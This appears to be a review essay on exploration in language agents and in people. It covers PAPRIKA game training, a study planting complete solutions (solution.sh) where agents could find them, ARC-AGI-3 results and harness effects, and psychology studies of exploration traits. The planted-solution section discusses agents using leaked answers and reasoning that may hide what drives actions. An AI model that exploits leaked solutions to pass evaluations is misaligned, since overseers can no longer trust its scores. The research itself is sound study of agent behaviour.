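PAPRIKA's training discourages a general drive to explore. In most of the groups, asking a question that can't change the answer makes a game longer, and so less likely to be the better game in a pair. Tajwar and colleagues intended this because they want the model to gather only the information a task requires. They contrast this with intrinsic motivation, which may reward an agent for learning anything it can.

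Some of the improvement may come from better formatting rather than better exploration. In the games run by a fixed program, including the bandit, the model fails if it formats a single reply incorrectly. If the original model made such a mistake in 2% of its replies, it would fail about 35% of 21-reply bandit games for that reason alone. Five of the other nine groups also require reasoning and an answer in a set format, so training on them could raise the bandit score by teaching the format. Counting format failures separately would show how much this mattered.

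Pre-training is harder to control for. The model had probably read about Wordle, Battleship and multi-armed bandits before PAPRIKA's training began, so "no bandit training" means only that PAPRIKA's training contained no bandit games. Training on the other games may have made the model use strategies it already knew instead of teaching it new ones. Tajwar and colleagues say that their method works only if the original model already plays well some of the time, which is consistent with this explanation. Invented games would be a better test, but they might still have the same structure as games in the pre-training text.

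### Solutions that agents see and ignore

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, studied what agents do with useful information they weren't looking for. They placed a complete solution to each task where the agent would probably come across it. In two benchmarks, the solution was a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In the third, it was a command that, according to its help text, "returns the complete solution to this task".

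They recorded how often the agent saw the solution and how often it investigated it, for example by opening the file or running the command. They use the term "environmental curiosity" for the ability to recognise and investigate such unexpected but relevant information. The table shows both rates per attempt. Terminal-Bench tests varied tasks in a computer terminal, SWE-Bench Verified tests repairs to real software, and AppWorld tests everyday jobs, such as managing email, through simulated apps. Command A here is a Cohere model fine-tuned on terminal tasks.

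| Benchmark | gpt-oss-120b: saw / looked | GLM-4.7: saw / looked | Command A: saw / looked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 81.2% / 37.1% | 78.6% / 49.9% | 79.7% / 50.3% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 98.2% / 17.4% | 53.4% / 5.9% | 93.9% / 14.8% |
| AppWorld | 97.5% / 0.5% | 100% / 0.3% | 90.8% / 6.3% |

All three models date from 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

On Terminal-Bench, the instructions told agents to investigate every file they discovered before starting the task. With a basic prompt that lacked this instruction, gpt-oss-120b looked into the solution in only 23.1% of attempts. The Terminal-Bench rates in the table therefore partly measure whether agents follow instructions, and they overstate how often agents investigate without being told to.

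Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased the share of Terminal-Bench attempts in which it looked into the solution from 11.1% to 37.1%. It also saw the file more often, but even among attempts where it saw the file, the rate rose from 18% to 46%. On AppWorld, the rate stayed near zero at every setting.

Engländer and colleagues argue that encouraging environmental curiosity also improves performance on the original benchmarks. Their experiments with prompts support this, but another of their experiments shows that an agent can get better at its tasks while becoming less likely to investigate its surroundings. When they gave gpt-oss-120b a file-editing tool on SWE-Bench, its success rate rose from 46.9% to 50.9%, while the share of attempts in which it looked into the solution fell from 17.4% to 11.3%. The tool also improved performance on the original tasks.

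### Other reasons to leave a solution unread

When gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7 saw a planted solution but didn't look into it, their reasoning most often didn't mention it. The share of cases with no mention ranged from 50% for gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench to 99.6% for GLM-4.7 on AppWorld. Engländer and colleagues had GLM-4.7 classify the reasoning to test whether agents ignored solutions as possible traps or as cheating. GLM-4.7 found no case in which the agent rejected the solution as suspicious, and in at most 4.9% of cases the reasoning stated a preference for the agent's own approach.

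This makes deliberate avoidance less likely but doesn't rule it out. A model's written reasoning may omit some of what influences its actions, and training against using leaked answers could teach it to ignore them without saying so. However, more reasoning led to more interaction with the solution, which is evidence against deliberate avoidance. A model avoiding the solution on purpose would have little reason to open it more often when it thought for longer.

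The agents may also have failed to notice the solution. "Saw" means only that the solution appeared in the text the agent received, perhaps as one name in a long list of files. When the experimenters asked gpt-oss-120b, right after it first saw the file, to consider whether anything it had observed was relevant, it looked into the solution in 53.3% of attempts, compared with 37.1% otherwise. The model looked into the file about as often when it was called README.md as when it was called solution.sh.

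In some tasks, an agent may have had little to gain from the solution because it could succeed without it. But gpt-oss-120b completed 55.9% of Terminal-Bench tasks with the file present, and 81.7% when the task told it to find and run the file. The value of information V was therefore high on average, and c was low because looking took only a few commands, so an agent that reasoned well should usually have looked, with or without a general drive. The low rates count against a strong general drive in these models, but they also show that the models often miss information that would help them earn reward.

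### Whether curiosity transfers between domains

Engländer and colleagues trained versions of Command A on varied terminal tasks, AppWorld tasks and software repairs. gpt-oss-120b attempted each training task five times, and Command A learned to imitate the shortest successful attempt. Like PAPRIKA's preference for quick wins, this favours runs with little unnecessary investigation. The training tasks contained no planted solutions, so looking for one had no benefit.

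The last column below is the second rate divided by the first, or how often an agent investigated a solution after seeing it.

| Test | Training | Saw it | Looked into it | Looked, if it saw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | Terminal tasks | 79.7% | 50.3% | 63% |
| Terminal-Bench | AppWorld tasks | 65.2% | 40.8% | 63% |
| Terminal-Bench | Software repairs | 72.9% | 47.5% | 65% |
| AppWorld | Terminal tasks | 90.8% | 6.3% | 7% |
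| AppWorld | AppWorld tasks | 98.4% | 3.7% | 4% |
| SWE-Bench | Terminal tasks | 93.9% | 14.8% | 16% |
| SWE-Bench | Software repairs | 93.0% | 21.5% | 23% |

Engländer and colleagues compare a model trained on terminal tasks with one trained on repairs. Each model investigated solutions more often in its own domain, and they conclude that curiosity does not transfer across domains. The last column only partly supports this. On Terminal-Bench, the model trained on repairs investigated fewer solutions overall because it came across fewer of them, but it was slightly more likely than the model trained on terminal tasks to investigate a solution it had seen.

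On SWE-Bench, the advantage of training in the same domain remains after this adjustment (23% against 16%), but these figures come from a single training run of each model. The test domain mattered much more than the training domain. The model trained on terminal tasks investigated 63% of the solutions it saw on Terminal-Bench but 7% of those on AppWorld.

The pattern was different on AppWorld, where the model trained on AppWorld tasks investigated fewer solutions than the model trained on terminal tasks. Engländer and colleagues attribute this to narrow training, since they regard AppWorld's tasks as a small part of the range Terminal-Bench covers. Narrow training raised success on a single attempt to 44.2%, compared with 34.5% for broader training. But the chance of at least one success in ten attempts was about 66% after narrow training and 69% after broad training, which suggests that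 the narrowly trained agent kept trying similar approaches, as the fitted-habits hypothesis would predict.

Engländer and colleagues don't give interaction rates for Command A before the task-specific training, so the comparison can show which kind of training did better in each domain but not whether either kind increased or reduced curiosity. For example, both kinds could have raised the rate on SWE-Bench, which would mean some curiosity transferred from terminal tasks. Three attempts to train for environmental curiosity directly, including one that imitated runs with curious first moves, did not raise interaction rates.

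### How both results can hold

PAPRIKA and the planted-solution tests measure different things. In PAPRIKA's games, the model is told what to find and every question is a move in the game, so success depends on choosing good questions. In the planted-solution tests, the agent is given a job, and the most useful information is something it has no specific reason to look for. A model could be excellent at twenty questions and still overlook a solution that is clearly labelled. PAPRIKA's games contain no planted solutions, so training on them gives a model no practice at noticing one.

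PAPRIKA suggests that exploration skill can transfer between games with a similar structure, but the results with planted solutions suggest that agents often fail to act on useful information they didn't expect. Neither result supports a general drive to explore. PAPRIKA's success could come from a learned habit of asking questions that narrow down the possibilities, which suits the broad family of tasks where the goal is to identify something hidden.

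Differences in training may also explain some of the contrast. PAPRIKA's model learned from its own games and from comparisons with worse ones, whereas Command A imitated successful runs by another model. Training on comparisons worked better than imitation alone in the four game groups where Tajwar and colleagues checked. Command A also had 111 billion parameters, compared with Llama's 8 billion. Testing one model on planted solutions, before and after PAPRIKA training, would remove many of these differences.

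### Rewarding the model for learning something

A designer could instead reward an agent for gaining information. In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) studied whether an in-context learner's predictions can provide that reward. They want the reward to match Bayesian information gain, which measures how much an observation reduces uncertainty about the hidden facts of an environment.

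Rewarding surprise is simpler than rewarding information gain, but it can mislead the agent. If the agent flips a coin it knows to be fair, every flip is surprising but teaches it nothing about the coin. If the coin instead has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, the first flip reveals which, and later flips add nothing. A reward for surprise is the same for the first flip of either coin, while the information gain is zero for the fair coin and one bit for the other.

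Elmoznino and colleagues propose a reward that checks whether an observation helps predict what comes later:

r_t = Σ [log ρ(s_t′ | h_t′) − log ρ(s_t′ | h_t′ without s_t)]

The sum covers every later step t′ in the episode, and ρ is the probability that a frozen prediction network assigns to the observation s_t′, given the history h_t′. The second term is computed with the observation s_t hidden from the network. For the two-sided coin, hiding the first flip reduces the predicted probability of the second from 1 to ½, so the reward for the first flip is one bit. For the fair coin, hiding a flip doesn't change the predicted probabilities, so the reward is zero.

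This works when each result depends only on the agent's action and fixed hidden facts. In Mastermind, for example, the feedback depends on the guess and the code but not on earlier guesses. In such environments, the expected reward approaches the information gain as the episode gets longer. In general environments, an observation can help predict the next one without teaching the agent anything lasting. Knowing where a drifting boat is now helps predict where it will be next, even if the agent already understands the currents. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward based on a finite number of such predictions can equal information gain, on average, in every environment of this kind.

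Policies were trained to estimate an unknown function, play Mastermind and discover how potions change stones in a game called Alchemy. Rewarding surprise worked well in Mastermind and Alchemy without random noise. When misleading noise was added, policies trained on surprise did worse than random choice, while those trained on the new reward still did well. In function estimation, which always included noise, the new reward worked as well as training directly on the evaluation score.

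This method produces exploration that doesn't depend on an outside goal, but each policy was tested on the kind of environment it had trained on, so the results don't show that a policy trained on Mastermind would explore Alchemy well. Elmoznino and colleagues also note that large language models often assign inaccurate probabilities, which would be a problem if one were used to make the predictions.

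*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos et al., 2026) argues that current language agents should not be called curious. It says that a curious agent must predict how its environment will respond, improve those predictions through observation, choose actions because it expects to learn from them, and retain what it learns after the original text has left its context. For open-ended curiosity, the agent must also choose its own questions.

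Amayuelas and colleagues cite the planted-solution results as evidence that language agents don't measurably improve their predictions using what they observe. But those experiments measured whether agents opened a file or ran a command, not how well they predicted. When Engländer and colleagues put the solution in the task description, gpt-oss-120b often used it. The requirement to retain information is also separate from exploration skill, since an agent can search efficiently and then forget what it found when the conversation ends.

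Meta-RL comes closer to what Amayuelas and colleagues want because it trains an agent to learn while it acts. For language models, they give the example of *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, by Jiang and colleagues (2025). Tajwar and colleagues describe PAPRIKA as closely related to meta-RL, but each of its games lasts only one episode, so the model does not practice using one attempt to do better in the next, as an RL² agent does in a repeated maze. Tajwar and colleagues expect reinforcement learning on fresh games to work better than training on a fixed collection, but they did not test this.

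Amayuelas and colleagues also suggest a test for whether an agent acts in order to learn. Such an agent should prefer the most informative of several actions with similar value for the task, and this preference should disappear when the designers remove its intrinsic reward. But an ordinary language model has no separate intrinsic reward to remove, and a preference for informative actions isn't evidence of a general drive when the agent gives up no task value by following it.

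The planted-solution method could be a stricter test if the agent could run only a limited number of commands and the file had a label, of a kind the agent had learned to trust, marking it as about a different task. If the agent still opened such files under many unrelated goals, that would be evidence of a general drive.

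## Frontier models on games that do not state their goal

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of machine intelligence, released games that, unlike PAPRIKA's, don't state their goal. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small computer games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the controls, the rules and what counts as winning. The best models from the leading AI companies scored below 1% at first. By the autumn several scored close to 100%, though the scores depend heavily on what the test lets a model remember.

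### How the games work

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn the player presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell. Nothing on the screen changes until the player acts, so fast reactions don't help. A model receives each screen, called a frame, as text, along with the current level number. It is told only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win.

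The designers avoided words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". The games rely on ideas that nearly everyone has, for example that objects persist and that things fall. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic idea, and later levels combine it with new rules. To keep the games distinct, the designers checked whether a single program that solved two of them could be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. They also set a rule that a player choosing at random should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, although some opening levels are easier than that.

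The public game cd82 has a container, some paint and a target picture at the top left. A player could solve it like this:

1. The player presses keys to see what they do, and finds that one turns the container and another dips it in paint.
2. By dipping the container at different angles, the player learns that its position determines which side gets painted.
3. The player notices the picture at the top left and guesses that the aim is to reproduce it.
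4. The player turns the container to match the picture, dips it and sees whether the next level starts.

The first two steps reveal how the game works but not its goal. ARC Prize reports in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* that Claude Opus 4.7 had seen the container turn by its fourth move and had seen the paint by its sixth. It never connected these observations with the picture, and it scored 0%.

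### How human play sets the standard

Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level on their first encounter with it. For each level, it ranked the people who finished by how many actions they used and took the middle one as the baseline. A model that uses a actions on a level with a baseline of h scores

S = (h/a)²

with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that needs 20 gets 25%. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number, so the lowest score for a completed level is about 4%. Later levels count for more, and the final score is the average over all games.

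The score counts every action, whether the player is exploring or carrying out a plan, so it doesn't separate exploration skill from reasoning and planning. ARC Prize estimates how many extra actions people need for exploration by comparing the shortest known solution with the best first attempt by a person.

When ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person would solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published records of play that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

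Only 25 of the games are public. Another 55 are semi-private. ARC Prize uses these to test companies' models over the internet, accepting a small risk of leaks. The last 55 are for its yearly competition, and very few partners see them. The private games are harder than the public ones and share few of their rules. ARC Prize doesn't count public scores as evidence of progress, and to show why, it released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

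### Scores from March to November 2026

The table shows results on the semi-private games. ARC Prize now uses two harnesses, which are programs that connect a model to the test.

| Month | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
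| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | Not stated | 100.00% |

The first figure comes from the April revision of ARC Prize's paper. In a set of 55 five-level games, a model could earn 0.50% by completing only the first level of about four games at the human pace. Claude Opus 5 scored much higher, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model finished five public games that no model had finished before.

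The Standard scores aren't perfectly comparable because ARC Prize reworded the instructions before testing Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 1.5%. The new wording invited models to carry notes forward. ARC Prize did not retest the six earlier models because of the cost, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

ARC Prize's *Results* also lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% in November. The list doesn't name the harness, but its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter run. Other recent models still score very low. Inkling 2 Small scored only 2.55% on the games, despite scoring 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test whose puzzles show the solver everything at the start. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored a similar 83.9% on the puzzles but 72.44% on the games. Being able to solve puzzles from given information is evidently not enough for games where the player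 has to gather it, though a difference in harness could account for part of the gap between the two models' game scores.

### Why earlier models failed

ARC Prize analyzed 160 recorded games and reasoning traces from GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43%, and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18%. Language models did the first pass and people checked the findings. The most common failure, seen in cd82, was that a model correctly identified what an action did but didn't work out what that meant for the game as a whole.

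In the second type of failure, the models mistook a new game for one they knew. GPT-5.5 treated cd82 as a game about falling sand, and took ls20, a game about combining keys, for Breakout. It then wasted actions testing rules from the games it knew. A bandit agent with the wrong prior makes a similar mistake.

The third type was winning a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions using the incorrect hypothesis that a click teleported its character. That level could be won despite the error, but the second required pushing shapes into place, and the model kept clicking on the targets until it ran out of moves.

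These models explored, at least in the sense that they tried actions and noticed the effects. They were much worse at choosing actions that would test their theories. ARC Prize found that Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a false theory and act on it, while GPT-5.5 named many theories, sometimes including the right one, and didn't commit to any. The evidence on GPT-5.5 is slightly weaker because its reasoning came from a special run in which it was asked to describe its thinking.

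Simple search did surprisingly well in an earlier competition. In the summer of 2025, entrants built agents for a preview of the benchmark, which ARC Prize scored on three hidden games. The winner, StochasticGoose, learned to predict which actions would change the screen and tried those, scoring 12.58%. The runner-up built a map of the screens it had seen and scored 6.71%. Both explored as much of each game as they could to reach a win by chance. The games were different, so these scores can't be compared directly with the 0.50% from March 2026, but they suggest that broad exploration can win some levels without identifying the goal.

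### What the two harnesses change

In July, OpenAI argued that the official harness was making its models forget. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only its moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record holds about 42 frames. People need about 50 actions to complete the sixth level of the public game vc33, so a model could lose the record of a level's start before reaching its end.

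OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with two changes. It kept the model's private reasoning, and it replaced the oldest part of a long record with a summary, a step it calls compaction. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official harness.

ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out each company's special settings to keep comparisons fair, The Decoder reported. In September it began publishing results both with and without those settings. Under the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. Under the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning between requests, and compaction shortens long conversations. ARC Prize gives Astra's scores at each reasoning-effort setting in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

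| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning under the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning under the Standard harness. It also objects to the many news reports that compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores came from different harnesses.

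The model and the games are the same in both columns, so the gap must come from what the model can keep and reuse. Astra could choose informative actions, since it did so under the Provider Adapter, but it lost much of the benefit under the Standard harness. With reasoning set to none, there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the 61.5-point gain in that row probably came from better access to the game's history. Oddly, a low reasoning setting did worse than none under the Standard harness, possibly because a model with no private reasoning writes more of its thinking in its notes, which the harness keeps.

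Poor memory can look like poor exploration. An agent that forgets which boxes it has opened will reopen some of them, and on ARC-AGI-3 these repeats would count as wasted actions. An RL² agent would do just as badly if its hidden state were cleared after every step. OpenAI also trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the Standard harness tests them under conditions they weren't trained for.

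Memory wasn't the only problem for earlier models. Researchers at Duke University built a harness that let Claude Opus 4.6 search its own history with short programs. The model's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0.0% on another. ARC Prize concluded that harnesses built around known games don't carry over well to others. In ka59, Opus 4.7 did carry its mistaken theory from the first level to the second, so a better memory would not have corrected it.

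Memory seems to matter more with a stronger model. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% when it could search a log of the game and write scripts, compared with 30.16% in ARC Prize's July test. Scripts do more than help a model remember, so the gain may not all come from memory.

### How Astra played

Astra, run through the Provider Adapter at the maximum setting, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even once they could solve the games. It now describes the pattern as close to all or nothing, in that a model that understands the rules generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

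Astra kept track of what it had learned in notes, using a shorthand it invented for the positions of objects, the effect of each control and the order of planned moves. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 similarly wrote out equations for reflections.

ARC Prize also watched Astra in a more elaborate harness where it could run its own code. In tu93, a maze with guards, Astra began with a program for finding routes, then added programs for combat and moving patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. Opus 4.7 did not take this step in ka59, where nothing made it check why it had won.

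### What a high score is evidence of

A high score on the semi-private games is strong evidence that a model can find and reach unstated goals in unfamiliar games. The model's instructions don't state the goal, and it can't rely on brute force because extra actions lower its score. On the ladder of held-out goals, many of these games count as a new kind of objective in a new environment. XLand's agent, by comparison, receives its goal as an input.

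The games share a screen format and a small set of controls, and in all of them the reward is reaching the next level. The opening level is meant to teach the player, who usually needs to discover the goal only once per game. ARC Prize describes the benchmark as tightly bounded, with fixed rules and definite goals, and says it is not claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence. In *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Live Science reports a harsher view among independent researchers, that the record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation. In its description of the Provider Adapter, ARC Prize mentions only retained reasoning and compaction, neither of which gives the model information about a game.

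It is hard to tell from the scores where the ability came from, because the companies haven't disclosed their training data. ARC Prize warns in its paper that a developer could train a model on huge numbers of generated lookalike games, and suspects that something similar happened with its earlier puzzles. Gemini 3 Deep Think, for example, used the puzzles' number code for colours in its reasoning although nobody had given it the code. If Astra trained on thousands of similar games, its score would show transfer within a broad family of games. If it trained mostly on software and mathematics, the same score would be much more surprising, and better evidence that exploration skill carries over to unrelated rewards.

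The scores also do not show that models have a general tendency to explore. ARC Prize's paper suggests that the player picks its targets partly from its "own intrinsic drive", but the instructions tell the model to win, and a player has to explore to win a game without stated rules. V is high in every game, so an agent that explores only for reward would behave the same way as one with a general drive to explore.

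Astra's low action counts are mild evidence against a strong drive to find things out for their own sake. According to OpenAI, models aren't told how ARC Prize scores them, so Astra had no stated reason to save actions. An agent with such a drive could have tried every control and clicked on every object before finishing a level. A more direct test would take levels whose rules the model has already worked out, add switches that can't affect the outcome, and tell the model that the switches are useless and that every action lowers its score.

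## Whether people and animals explore alike across tasks

Psychologists and biologists have long looked for something like a general drive to explore in people and animals. If each person had the same level of exploration in every setting, someone who tries many slot machines in a laboratory game would also view many flats before renting one. Researchers usually test this by giving the same people several tasks and correlating their scores. A correlation near 1 means that the people who explore most in one task also explore most in another, and a correlation near 0 means that one score does not help predict the other.

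Transfer of learning and stable differences between individuals need separate evidence, because either can occur without the other. Suppose that training people to open more boxes in one game leads each of them to try three more arms in a bandit task. Exploration has transferred, even if the people who open the most boxes aren't the ones who try the most arms. Some people might also explore more than others in every task throughout their lives, even though training them in one task changes nothing in the next.

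### People who explore in one task may not in another

In *Foraging, exploration, or search?*, von Helversen, Mata and colleagues (2018) gave 261 people two versions of each of three tasks. In a fishing game, exploring meant visiting more ponds. In a bandit task with five arms, it meant switching arms often. In a hiring game, where players saw applicants one at a time, it meant considering more of them before accepting one.

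People behaved consistently within each game. *Self-guided transitions and creative idea search* (Koutstaal, 2025) gives the correlations between the two versions of each game as 0.82 for fishing, 0.95 for the bandit and 0.62 for hiring. But von Helversen and colleagues found no single factor behind exploration in all three games. People who switched arms more often in the bandit seemed to explore slightly less in the other two games.

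The three games differ in ways that could hide a common tendency. For example, a pond runs out of fish, but an arm does not run out of payouts. In *Testing the convergent validity, domain generality, and temporal stability of selected measures*, Anvari, Billinger and colleagues (2024) therefore chose five tasks they considered more alike. They tested 678 people and had 254 of them repeat everything a month later. The participants also filled in four questionnaires about how much they search and explore in general.

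The table's third column gives Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistent scores are across the rounds of a task or the items of a questionnaire. The last column gives the correlation between people's scores a month apart.

| Measure | What counts as exploring | Agreement within a session | Correlation after a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, switching | Pulling a different arm from the last one | 0.90 | 0.51 |
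| Bandit, not exploiting | Pulling an arm other than the best so far | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Alien game, distance | Changing many features of the best design so far | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Alien game, new designs | Submitting designs not tried before | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Boxes | Paying to open more boxes before stopping | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Sampling | Taking more free draws before choosing a button | 0.90 | 0.47 |
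| Observe or bet | Watching a light instead of betting on its colour | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Questionnaires | Reporting that one searches or explores a lot | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.59 to 0.77 |

In the alien game, players design works of art by turning ten features on or off, and each design earns a hidden price. One of the four questionnaires has only one question, so it has no figure for agreement within a session.

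The seven behavioural measures form 19 pairs across different tasks. Only two pairs had statistically significant correlations, of 0.17 and 0.23, and both involved the alien game's distance score and a bandit measure. In 13 pairs, the correlation was reliably below 0.2, the minimum Anvari and colleagues had set for saying that two measures capture the same thing. The other four pairs were inconclusive.

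The sampling and "observe or bet" tasks are among the 13, although both separate gathering information from earning rewards. Results for this pair also show that small samples can mislead. A pilot study with 38 people found a correlation of 0.44, whereas Meyers and Kohler had found −0.33 with 56.

Similar results come from tasks where people search for words, ideas or shapes. Koutstaal describes a study by Mekern and colleagues that used five tasks, including a bandit and a word search. The tendency to switch correlated significantly in only one of the ten pairs of tasks, between finding unusual uses for objects and drawing varied designs. *FoMo*, a recent paper on visual foraging, suggests that people who search a screen in a consistent way may be using a strategy they chose for that task rather than an innate skill. *Stable individual differences in strategies within, but not between, visual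 search tasks* describes a similar pattern in its title.

### What a behavioural score measures

One reason for the disagreement may be that these scores mix a person's exploration tendency with how well the person judges when exploring pays. In the box task, twenty boxes contain random values between 0 and 10. The player earns the highest value found, minus a fee c for each box opened. If the best value so far is z, opening another box raises it on average by

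(10 − z)² / 20

A player who wants the most points should continue while this is greater than c and stop once z reaches 10 − √(20c). At the lowest fee in the experiment, 0.05, the player should keep opening boxes until z reaches 9, which takes about nine boxes on average. At the highest fee, 0.4, a value of about 7.2 is enough, and finding one takes three or four boxes.

The participants opened 5.45 boxes on average. A person who opened twelve boxes regardless of the fee might enjoy finding out what is inside, or might overestimate the chance of a better value. The number of boxes opened doesn't show which is true, and someone who misjudges one game may not misjudge another. A purer measure of the tendency to explore would count only the boxes a person opened after the expected gain fell below the fee.

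### How unreliable measures hide a common trait

Chance also weakens correlations. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation that comes from real differences between people instead of luck. If two tasks measure traits whose true correlation is r, and their scores have reliabilities ρ₁ and ρ₂, the correlation a researcher can expect to observe is

r_observed = r × √(ρ₁ρ₂)

Suppose the true correlation between two measures is 0.6 and their reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.4. The observed correlation would be about 0.27, which is 0.6 times the square root of the product of the reliabilities (about 0.45). Dividing an observed correlation by that square root estimates the true one.

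Anvari and colleagues' results depend heavily on which reliability estimate is used to correct the correlations between tasks. Using agreement between rounds in one session accounts for luck within the task. Using the correlation after a month also counts real changes in how a person plays as error, which suits the question of whether people have a lasting trait. But it may overcorrect. Someone restless on the day of the test may explore more in every task that day, which raises the observed correlation even though the restlessness isn't a lasting trait.

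When corrected with the single-session reliabilities, the two significant correlations rise from 0.17 and 0.23 to about 0.20 and 0.27. With the month-long reliabilities, they rise to about 0.30 and 0.41. For the 13 pairs with correlations below 0.2, that upper limit rises to at most 0.26 with the single-session reliabilities and at most 0.42 with the month-long ones.

The correlations therefore remain weak or, at most, moderate after the correction. If a strong common trait produced a true correlation of 0.6 between every pair of tasks, even the least reliable of those 13 pairs should have correlated at about 0.28. Anvari and colleagues also reject unreliability as the explanation, because their behavioural measures agreed within a session about as well as the questionnaires did. That argument is weaker for a lasting trait, since retest correlations after a month averaged 0.54 for the behavioural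 measures and 0.70 for the questionnaires.

They also fitted statistical models that estimate the traits behind the scores. A model with one general exploration trait fitted poorly, scoring 0.47 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit. The best model scored 0.99. It had separate traits for the bandit, the alien game and the questionnaires, with the remaining three tasks unrelated to anything else. In the half of the data used to build this model, the bandit and alien-game traits correlated at 0.32, so those two tasks may have a little in common.

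Unreliability explains even less of the result from the fishing, bandit and applicant tasks. The two versions of the fishing game correlated at 0.82 and the two versions of the bandit at 0.95, so correcting for unreliability would enlarge the correlation between the two games by only about 13%. The correction also can't make a negative correlation positive.

### Bandit tasks agree better with one another

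In *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025) compared tasks with more in common. They gave 236 people three bandit tasks and tested 175 of them again six weeks later. One task had two arms whose average payouts sometimes drifted during rounds of ten pulls. The "restless" bandit had four arms whose payouts drifted throughout 200 pulls. In the Horizon task, players made four forced choices between two arms and then either one or six free choices, so information was supposed to be more useful in the longer rounds.

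The researchers fitted a mathematical model to each person's choices. Directed exploration is the extra weight a person gives an arm because its payout is uncertain. Value-guided exploration, as they call it, is the influence of an arm's expected payout on the choice. They also recorded how often people switched arms. The last column of the table shows the observed correlations corrected for the measures' reliability over six weeks. The correction for switching uses a reliability of 0.62, the middle of the range that Witte and colleagues report.

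| Measure | Tasks compared | Observed correlation | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | Each pair of the three tasks | 0.36 to 0.49 | About 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Directed exploration | Two-armed and restless | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| Directed exploration | Horizon with each of the others | 0.12 and 0.17 | 0.31 and 0.43 |
| Value-guided exploration | Two-armed and restless | −0.17 | −0.36 |

The corrected figures are rough, but some correlations are far stronger than those between the more varied tasks. Unreliability hid a good deal of agreement here. It can't explain the negative correlation, which becomes more negative after the correction. Witte and colleagues attribute the negative correlation to the model for the two-armed task, which included a third kind of exploration that was hard to distinguish from value-guided exploration.

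They removed the third kind, used only the long rounds of the Horizon task and looked for traits common to all three bandits. They found a value-guided trait that was very stable over six weeks, with a correlation of 0.78. But this trait may reflect careful play more than a wish to find things out. People who score high on it reliably pick the arm with the higher expected payout, which earned more reward in simulations of all three tasks. The trait also correlated at 0.37 with working memory, the ability to hold and update information in mind.

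Directed exploration is closer to a general drive, but the evidence that it is a trait shared across tasks is weaker. The model that included it could be estimated from the second session's data but not from the first. In the first session alone, the trait depended heavily on the restless bandit and hardly at all on the Horizon task. On average, people avoided uncertain arms in the restless bandit, although seeking them out would have earned more.

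The Horizon task also happened to test whether people seek worthless information. After the four forced choices, trying the less familiar arm never changed the model's estimate of which arm was better, so the value of information was zero. People slightly preferred the less familiar arm in the long rounds of the first session and showed no preference for it in the second. This counts against a strong drive to explore. But nobody told the participants that the information was worthless, so even the slight preference may have reflected a reasonable guess that it was useful.

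Witte and colleagues suggest that their three tasks gave more consistent results than Anvari and colleagues' tasks because all three were bandits. If so, the common trait may cover choosing repeatedly between options but not deciding when to stop a search. This explanation fits two small studies by Dale and colleagues, cited by Anvari and colleagues, in which exploration correlated at 0.48 and 0.64 between two very similar games.

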